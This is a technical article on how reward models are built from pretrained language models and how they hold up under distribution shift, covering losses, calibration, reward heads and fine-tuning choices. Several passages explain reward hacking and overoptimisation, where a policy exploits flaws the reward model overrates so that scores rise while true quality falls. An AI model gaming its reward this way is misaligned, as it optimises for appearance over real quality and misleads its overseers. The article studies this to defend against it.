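# Reward models built from pretrained language models, and how they hold up when the policy changes

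## What is a reward model, and what does distribution shift mean for one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers use reward models to train for qualities that no simple program can check, such as helpfulness or good storytelling. People compare thousands or tens of thousands of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then replace human judgments for the far larger number of responses that the chatbot generates during training.

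Most reward models begin as language models. Developers take a network already trained on a large body of text, replace its output layer with one that returns a score, and train it briefly on human comparisons of responses. They then use the score to train a second language model. The second model's responses change as it learns, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it learned from. This mismatch between training data and later data is usually called *distribution shift*.

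### The training pipeline

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently, but it has not yet been trained to do what a user asks.

*Supervised fine-tuning* narrows that gap. Developers continue training the model on example answers so that it imitates them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. The fine-tuned model then serves as the *reference model*, the starting point for later training.

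The next step is to collect *preference pairs*. The reference model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute marks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers in early trials could not score quality consistently on a fine-grained scale. Comparisons are noisy too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers judging summaries agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labellers may also reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the reasons not to treat such labels as ground truth.

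Developers then train the reward model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. They usually start from a copy of the pretrained or fine-tuned language model.

The last stage uses the score to improve the *policy*, the language model that writes the responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. No person needs to look at these responses, which is both the method's appeal and its weakness. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on two million scored responses in a run. For their simplest tasks, the reward model had learned from 5,000 human comparisons, one for every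 400 responses it scored.

*Best-of-n* is an alternative that avoids the compute needed for retraining. The reference model generates n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. This still counts as a form of optimisation, because the responses users receive have been selected for high scores.

### The two formulas

The standard way to turn scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

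P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

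The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the predicted choices, so the training data don't fix the absolute level of the scores. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran one reward model over several public collections of preference pairs. The preferred responses in one collection averaged −4.23, while the rejected responses in another averaged 12.08. This doesn't show that the rejected responses were better, because training never compared responses to different prompts.

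The formula also simplifies how people choose. It implies that labellers almost never err when one response scores much higher than the other, and Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple training loss, and the model does not require human values to be a single number.

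The second formula is the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from the training set. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The number β sets how much the algorithm subtracts for each nat. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the algorithm subtracts 2.3β from that response's score.

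Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. In giving the second reason, they acknowledged that the score is trustworthy only for responses similar to the training data.

Best-of-n has no β, but its distance from the reference model can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this formula to place best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale. Picking the best of 16 responses moves the output by about 1.8 nats and the best of 1,000 by about 5.9, so each extra nat requires considerably more samples than the one before.

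### From Atari games to chatbots

Learned rewards were in use before they were applied to language. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and asked them to pick the better clip. One neural network learned a reward from these choices while another learned to maximise it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

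Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the policy learned to continue stories in a requested style, and human judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. But when trained to summarise articles with 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked the copies, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. If so, the reward model had learned to reward what was easy to check as well as what labellers valued in a summary.

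In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning. Some of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

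With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to whatever users typed in. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method is generally called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

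### Where learned reward models fit in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning that developers now do needs no reward model. If a task has a checkable answer, a short program can score it by comparing a calculation's result with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. The program always gives the same answer the same score, uses almost no compute, and can't be swayed by flattery, so the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data for the language model Mellum 2 had a programmatic check, so its developers did not need to train a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

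Open-ended requests mostly have no such check, and learned rewards are still used for them. In Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, for example, Chang and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages and left RLHF, with a scalar Bradley–Terry reward model, for the last, to minimise the time the policy spent training on a reward it could game. As judged by another language model, that stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a benchmark of hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The team left prompts with complex constraints and agentic tasks out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably assess them.

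Other laboratories have moved away from the single-number design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process with no conventional scalar reward model. For hard-to-check tasks, DeepSeek used a rubric-guided *generative reward model*, which writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes sending each training sample to either a checking program or a reward model, and using a generative reward model to train for chat quality. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, on the grounds that generative models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

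Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of their use for reasoning tasks, describes using them to pick among candidate answers to a user's question and to filter model-generated text for later training.

### Accuracy and calibration

Saying that a reward model gets worse under distribution shift requires a measure of how good it is. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, applied the usual measures for classifiers to reward models. *Accuracy* is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred, so random guessing gets 50%.

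The *confidence* of a reward model on a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it ranks first, which can never be below 0.5. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of 100 pairs ranked with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. One sorts the pairs into bins by confidence (LeVine and colleagues used ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of pairs in it:

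ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of pairs, |Bₘ| is the number of pairs in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Take ten pairs. On five of them the reward model has a confidence of 0.6 and ranks three correctly, so accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and the gap is zero. On the other five it has a confidence of 0.9 but again ranks only three correctly, which leaves a gap of 0.3. Accuracy over all ten is 60%, and the ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. (Ten pairs are far too few for a real measurement, since one lucky ranking would move a bin by 20 points.)

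The ECE can change while accuracy stays the same. Doubling every score in this example changes no rankings, so accuracy stays at 60%, but the confidences rise to about 0.69 and 0.99, and the ECE rises to 0.24.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *prompt shift* occurs when the prompts differ from those in the reward model's training data. A reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts may have to score legal advice or summaries of news articles.

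In a *response shift*, the prompts resemble those in the reward model's training data but the responses do not, perhaps because they are longer, in another language, or written by a different language model. LeVine and colleagues separated the effects of prompt and response shifts by translating only the prompts, or only the responses, out of English.

Optimisation itself also causes a shift. It resembles a response shift, since the prompts stay the same and the responses change, but an optimised policy produces its responses because they score highly. A response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. By contrast, a user who writes in French doesn't know what mistakes the reward model makes, and the reward model may or may not misjudge French text.

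Suppose the reference model writes 16 responses of equal quality, and the reward model scores them with random errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Its scores are right on average across all 16. But best-of-16 returns the response with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest positive error, so its score is on average about 1.8 points too high.

Reinforcement learning can take this further, because it changes how often each kind of response occurs. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a stylistic trick that appears in one of every thousand reference responses. Only about one pair in 500 contains the trick, so the flaw lowers accuracy on test pairs from the reference model by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But because the trick raises its reward, the policy may learn to use it in most of its answers. Accuracy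 on the old test pairs stays the same, but the relevant measure is now *on-policy accuracy*, the share of pairs written by the current policy that the reward model ranks correctly. No one can measure this before that policy exists. In the bad case, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*.

Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a policy far from its starting point would expose the reward model to a "large distributional shift", and they tested collecting new labels on the policy's output as it changed. On one of their summarising tasks, human judges preferred the policy trained with new labels 71% of the time. On the style tasks, the new labels made almost no difference, so a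 policy can also change while its reward model still works on its output.

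## How is a language model turned into a reward model?

Developers replace the model's output layer, a small part of the network, and keep the rest. The part they keep, the *backbone*, turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). The original output layer turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its replacement, the *reward head*, is much smaller and produces a single score. Training then adjusts the head and usually some or all of the backbone.

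### The reward head

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. We write h for the vector that leaves the last layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, h contains 4,096 numbers, and the output layer is a matrix with a row for each of about 128,000 tokens. The dot product of h and a token's row is that token's score as the next one in the text.

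A reward head needs only one row, w, and usually a bias, b:

r = w·h + b

Here w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, with one product for each entry of the vector. For a model of this size, the head replaces about 525 million numbers with 4,097. Common software lets users make this change with one setting. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code that loads Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier with a single output.

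The vector w is a direction, and the score measures how far h extends along it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models that is built around this fact. Because each layer adds its output to h, the score is a sum of contributions, one from each part of each layer. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, the last three layers contributed the most. The score gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

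Earlier layers also affect the score. Nadaf also replaced the output of one part of the model at a time with that part's output for the rejected response. On a pair about helpfulness, the score changed most when the replaced part was in the first two layers. The test covered only three pairs per model, but the result is unsurprising, since the head computes the score from the backbone's final output, which depends on every layer.

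Some heads are more elaborate. *OR Else* (2026) describes a head with a 512-unit hidden layer and about a million parameters, on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter backbone. The reward model ArmoRM has 19 outputs for different qualities and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. No single direction w accounts for every score in either case.

Most transformers also normalise h just before the output layer, and the reward model keeps this step. Llama models divide h by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Doubling h therefore leaves the score unchanged, so a response can't get a high score just because its vector is long. For a given w, the normalisation also keeps scores within a limited range, even though the head has no squashing function to cap them.

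### Why the score comes from the last token

The backbone produces a vector for every token, and the reward model uses only the last one. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token's vector depends on that token and earlier ones, so only the final token's vector can depend on the whole prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares the final token to the special classification token in BERT, an older language model that processes text in both directions and can therefore collect information about a passage at its first position.

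The final token is usually an end-of-sequence marker. The head could also return a number at any other position, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard method discards those numbers in both training and use. Nothing in the training makes them good predictions of preference.

This makes it easy to read the wrong number without noticing. Software processes sequences in batches and fills the shorter ones to a common length with padding tokens. Suppose a batch is ten positions wide and one sequence has seven tokens followed by three padding tokens. The score should come from position 7, but code that takes the last column reads position 10, which is padding. Code that counts the real tokens correctly reads position 7. But if the padding comes first, the text occupies positions 4 to 10, and the same code reads position 7, in the middle of the text,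 instead of position 10.

A subtler error can occur when developers use the same token to mark the end of a sequence and to pad it. Code that searches for the last non-padding token, as the example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does by default, then needs a separate record of which tokens are padding. Without one, it treats the real end-of-sequence token as padding and selects the token before it. None of these errors produces a warning. A reward model may partly adapt to a wrong position if the error was present throughout training, but not if it first appears when developers start using the model's scores.

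Truncation causes a similar problem. Developers set a maximum length, such as the 512 tokens in *OR Else*, and cut off whatever exceeds it. If the cut falls inside the response, the score comes from an unfinished sentence, and a mistake after the cut can't affect it. If the prompt alone fills the limit, the two inputs in a pair become identical and the pair provides no training signal. A limit long enough for the reference model's responses may also become too short if the policy learns to write longer ones.

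### The loss and its gradient

Let r₊ be the score of the preferred response and r₋ the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of the choice that the person actually made is p = σ(r₊ − r₋). The training loss is its negative logarithm:

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers this loss, so what matters is the slope. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and dividing by σ(z) gives the derivative of log σ(z), which is 1 − σ(z). Therefore:

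∂L/∂r₊ = −(1 − p) and ∂L/∂r₋ = 1 − p

The loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down with equal force. This force equals the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong choice. For example, if the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.69, so the loss is 0.37 and the force is 0.31.

| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Probability p | Loss | Gradient factor 1 − p |
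|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the ranking becomes more badly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it, not quite correctly, as largest for pairs with similar scores. The difference matters because some labels are wrong, and once the reward model has learned to rank most pairs correctly, a mislabeled pair can affect training more than almost any other.

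The next step is to work out how the force changes the parameters. For the head, the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂w = −(1 − p)(h₊ − h₋)

Each update moves w in the direction of h₊ − h₋, the difference between the two hidden vectors. The gradient also passes through w to the backbone with the same strength, moving h₊ in the direction of w and h₋ in the opposite direction.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect on the head. Let w = (0.8, −0.4), h₊ = (2, 1), h₋ = (1, 1) and b = 0, which gives the scores 1.2 and 0.4 again. The vectors differ only in their first entry, so only the first entry of w changes. With a step size of 0.1, it rises from 0.8 to 0.831, and the new scores are 1.262 and 0.431. Both scores rise, including the rejected response's, because the two responses share the same w. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, which widens from 0.8 to 0.831.

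The size of the update in this formula depends on the distance between h₊ and h₋ as well as on how wrong the ranking is. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that this is at least approximately true for the backbone too. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different vectors, so they produce a large update. Two solutions to a coding problem that differ by one logical error produce a small update even if the reward model ranks them wrongly, because their vectors are similar.

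Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two vectors, relative to a running average. They tested it on two small starting models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs, rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on its reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points. The larger gains on reasoning pairs fit the explanation, since those pairs had the closest vectors.

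### Why absolute scores have no fixed meaning

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient, since (r₊ + c(x)) − (r₋ + c(x)) = r₊ − r₋. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

The bias b adds the same constant to the reward for every prompt. Its gradient is exactly zero, so the pairwise loss never changes it, and developers can leave it out.

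The size of the gaps affects the loss, but gaps are comparable between two reward models only if both learned them in the same way. Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points for the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, whose 19 outputs come from a regression on ratings. Yet the two were about equally accurate on simple diagnostic pairs, at 93.5% and 94.2%.

In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes every policy's expected reward equally, so the best policy stays the same. Doubling the scores changes the best policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty β. Developers still tend to centre the scores near zero, because practical algorithms must learn to estimate the expected reward, and a large offset makes this harder.

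The simplest method is to adjust b after training so that the average score on a chosen set of responses is zero. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, instead rescaled the scores during reinforcement learning to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then clipped them at −3 and 3. A third option is to train the reward model with a penalty that keeps the scores in each batch summing to about zero. When Xie and colleagues tried such a penalty, average accuracy was 72.23%, against 72.25% without it. This is about as expected, since shifting the level of the scores shouldn't change the rankings.

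### Which language model to start from

Developers can start from a base model, which has only been pretrained, or from one further trained as an assistant. Two papers compared these options on models descended from Llama 3.1 8B. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained each reward model for one pass over a small preference dataset. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used about 350,000 preference pairs and a harder test, in which the reward model usually must pick the one good response out of four. The scores in the two columns are therefore not comparable.

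| Starting model | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preference pairs | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after final reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both groups got the worst results from the base model. The training stages after supervised fine-tuning lowered scores in the first study but made almost no difference in the second. The second study's larger preference dataset may have offset the harm from those stages, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell. An instruction-tuned or supervised fine-tuned model looks like a safe choice, but there is little evidence for a more specific recommendation.

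The family of the starting model also matters. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on mathematics, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times as large, scored 69.9%. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are strong at mathematics, and that strength seems to carry over to reward models built on them.

The most accurate reward model is not always the best one for training a policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the supervised fine-tuned Tulu model with different reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which started at 54.1. Nine reward models built on Tulu models and trained on familiar prompts raised the score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were more accurate on the test set but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The experiment used a single starting policy,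 but the gap is large and persisted when the researchers changed the KL penalty. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model family rather than simply download the top scorer.

### Initial values, learning rate and number of passes

The head has no pretrained values, so developers usually fill w with small random numbers, as in *CRISP* (2026). The size of these numbers affects how much the scores vary before training. After normalisation, the entries of h have a typical size of about 1. If the 4,096 entries of w have a standard deviation of 0.02, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √4096, or 1.3.

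Much larger initial entries in w would make the untrained reward model's scores differ widely at random, and the resulting errors would send large gradients into a backbone that already worked well. Starting w at exactly zero disturbs the backbone less. Every response then gets the same score, and the first update changes only the head because the gradient to the backbone is multiplied by w.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Published rates are low and tend to fall as models grow. *CRISP* trains the whole network, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one with 4 billion. Ahrabian and colleagues searched between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each of 40 models of up to about 10 billion parameters. *OR Else* uses a higher rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is less risky because it trains only the head.

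Developers also usually limit training to a single pass over the preference pairs. *RLBFF* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that Bradley–Terry reward models overfit with more passes. Malik and colleagues tested this rule by training the supervised fine-tuned Tulu model on 270,000 pairs at three learning rates. The table gives the resulting scores on RewardBench 2.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
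|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the highest learning rate, every extra pass made the results worse, which fits the rule. At the two lower rates, a second pass raised the score by about three points and a third added nothing. So the right number of passes depends on the learning rate, and one is too few in some settings. Eight of the study's 18 best combinations of starting model and data used two passes.

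Overfitting is easiest to see by comparing the loss on training pairs with the loss on pairs held back from training. The training loss keeps falling, partly because the reward model can always lower it a little by widening the reward gap in pairs it already ranks correctly. On new pairs, wider gaps increase the loss when the model ranks a pair incorrectly.

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, with a gap of 3 points between the two scores in every pair. Its average loss is 0.65. If further training doubles every gap, accuracy stays at 80% but the average loss rises to 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all responses the same score. Accuracy may also fall later, as the reward model memorises wrong labels and accidental features of the training pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues guarded against this by saving the model every 20 updates and keeping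 the version with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs.

This kind of overfitting doesn't always make the policy worse. The reward model that fell to 49.8 after three passes still produced a PPO policy that scored 60.2, about as good as any in the study. It did worse at choosing the best of 16 responses, scoring 48.0, while the other reward models built on Tulu models and trained on the same kind of prompts scored 51.2 to 53.8 (excluding a few that the group had deliberately made bad).

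### Margins and other changes to the loss

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response was. A *margin* m adds this information to the loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as −log σ(r₊ − r₋ − m). For the pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4, setting m = 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80 and the gradient factor from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly.

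*Label smoothing* has roughly the opposite effect. It treats each label as, say, 90% certain, so the gradient factor becomes 0.9 − p. Training then widens the gap only until p reaches 0.9, at about 2.2 points, and narrows it beyond that. This limits the very large gaps that come with overfitting and allows for some mistaken labels.

Neither idea helped when Xie and colleagues compared both with the plain loss. They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs. The plain loss gave average accuracies of 72.3% and 75.2%. Adding a margin gave 71.2% and 74.2%, and label smoothing gave 70.0% and 74.4%. Using the margin to weight the loss, so that clear preferences count for more, raised one average slightly and lowered the other.

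A one-point difference is close to the sampling error on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, so the results don't show that margins reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that noisy margin labels may be the cause, in which case better labels could change the outcome. They measured accuracy, however, so label smoothing might still improve calibration.

### A complete recipe

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built matching reward models from two companies' language models. They published the code, the reward models and enough detail for others to repeat the training, which used the following settings.

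| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or Gemma 2 2B Instruct |
| Data | Skywork v0.2, about 77,000 preference pairs |
| Loss | Plain Bradley–Terry |
| Backbone training | Low-rank adaptation (small added matrices), rank 32, scaling factor 64 |
| Passes over the data | 2 |
| Optimiser and learning rate | AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 16 pairs, as four groups of four |
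| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens |

Two passes over 77,000 pairs in batches of 16 come to about 9,600 updates. The group fixed the random seeds and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 updates, which let them follow how its scores changed during training.

*CRISP* uses a similar recipe but trains the entire backbone. It also uses the plain loss and two passes, with batches of 32 pairs and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and keeps the final version of the model.

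## How much of the network must be trained, and what remains from pretraining?

Developers can train the reward head alone and leave the backbone unchanged, or they can train the whole network. Many choose something in between, such as *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only these two matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 32, that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

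Training less of the network takes less compute and leaves more of the pretrained network unchanged. This can help the reward model score unfamiliar text accurately, but the pretrained network may also have biases that are undesirable in a reward model.

### Head only, LoRA and full fine-tuning

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues trained reward models from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, some with a frozen backbone and others with LoRA. They varied the number of preference pairs and measured accuracy on three test sets. One came from Unified-Feedback, the source of the training pairs, and the other two, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, had different prompts and responses.

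| Test set | Trained part | 8,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | Head only | 62.2 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | LoRA | 66.1 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| HHH-Alignment | Head only | 68.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| HHH-Alignment | LoRA | 65.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| MT-Bench | Head only | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench | LoRA | 67.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |

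Training on fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs by less than two points, while LoRA gained six points from the same increase. The frozen model was therefore limited by what its head could extract from the backbone. It clearly beat LoRA in only one case, on HHH-Alignment after training on 8,000 pairs. That test set has about 220 pairs, so each score has a sampling error of about three points and the difference could be due to chance.

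*Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on synthesising training data, also reports that LoRA improved reward models more than training the head alone.

Going from LoRA to training the whole network improves accuracy much less. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on Google's PaLM 2 models. The table gives accuracy for the largest and smallest of the three sizes they trained.

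| Model | Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Operating a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | Whole network | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| PaLM 2 S | LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| PaLM 2 S | LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | Whole network | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | LoRA, rank 4 | not reported | 77.8 | 73.2 | 85.8 |

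On the larger model, LoRA at rank 4 beat full training in two of the four comparisons and lost in the other two. Even rank 1 stayed within about two and a half points of full training. LoRA did slightly worse on the smallest model, though not on every task. It trained less than 0.1% of the large model's parameters, used 43% to 74% as much peak memory as full training, and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. All the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so these results don't show which method handles unfamiliar responses better.

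Partial training can also work on very small models. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate 400-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions, for chat, reasoning and safety. Pan froze some of the lower layers and tried both full updates and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The best reasoning model used DoRA and scored 91.2% on RewardBench, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 90.6%. On chat, the small model scored 78.8% and the large one 89.7%.

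That comparison favors the small models, because each was given both responses at once and filled in a blank to pick the better one, while an ordinary reward model scores each response alone. A single model of the same size trained on all three kinds of data scored only 76.7% on reasoning. Pan didn't test the techniques separately, so we don't know how much the frozen layers or DoRA contributed.

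### Reading more of a frozen network

The frozen models in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have done poorly partly because the head saw only one vector, from the last token at the last layer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, gave a linear head far more to read. Their method, SWIFT, takes the vectors that a language model produces while writing an answer, from every layer and every token. For each token t, one linear function returns a reward rₜ and another returns a weight gₜ, which a logistic function keeps between 0 and 1. The score of the answer is the weighted average:

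R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ

For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. It was trained on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers per question, each labelled correct or incorrect. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Llama 3.1 8B got 47.2% right with a single answer. Using SWIFT to pick the best of 64 new answers raised this to 62.6%, while the best conventional reward model reached 53.4%.

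SWIFT had an advantage over the conventional reward models because the group trained it separately for each dataset and each language model, but used the conventional ones ready-made. Eurus-7B, a reward model that the group fine-tuned on the same kind of solutions, is a fairer comparison. Averaged over three language models and three sample counts, SWIFT scored 57.5% on MATH and Eurus-7B scored 51.1%. The gap was smaller on the easier GSM8K, at 89.0% to 88.4%.

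A linear head can extract a good deal of information from a frozen network about whether the network's own answer is correct. SWIFT's labels didn't measure human preference, which is a different target. SWIFT also depends on the vectors of the model that wrote the answer. If that model is the policy, every update changes those vectors, and the head may need retraining.

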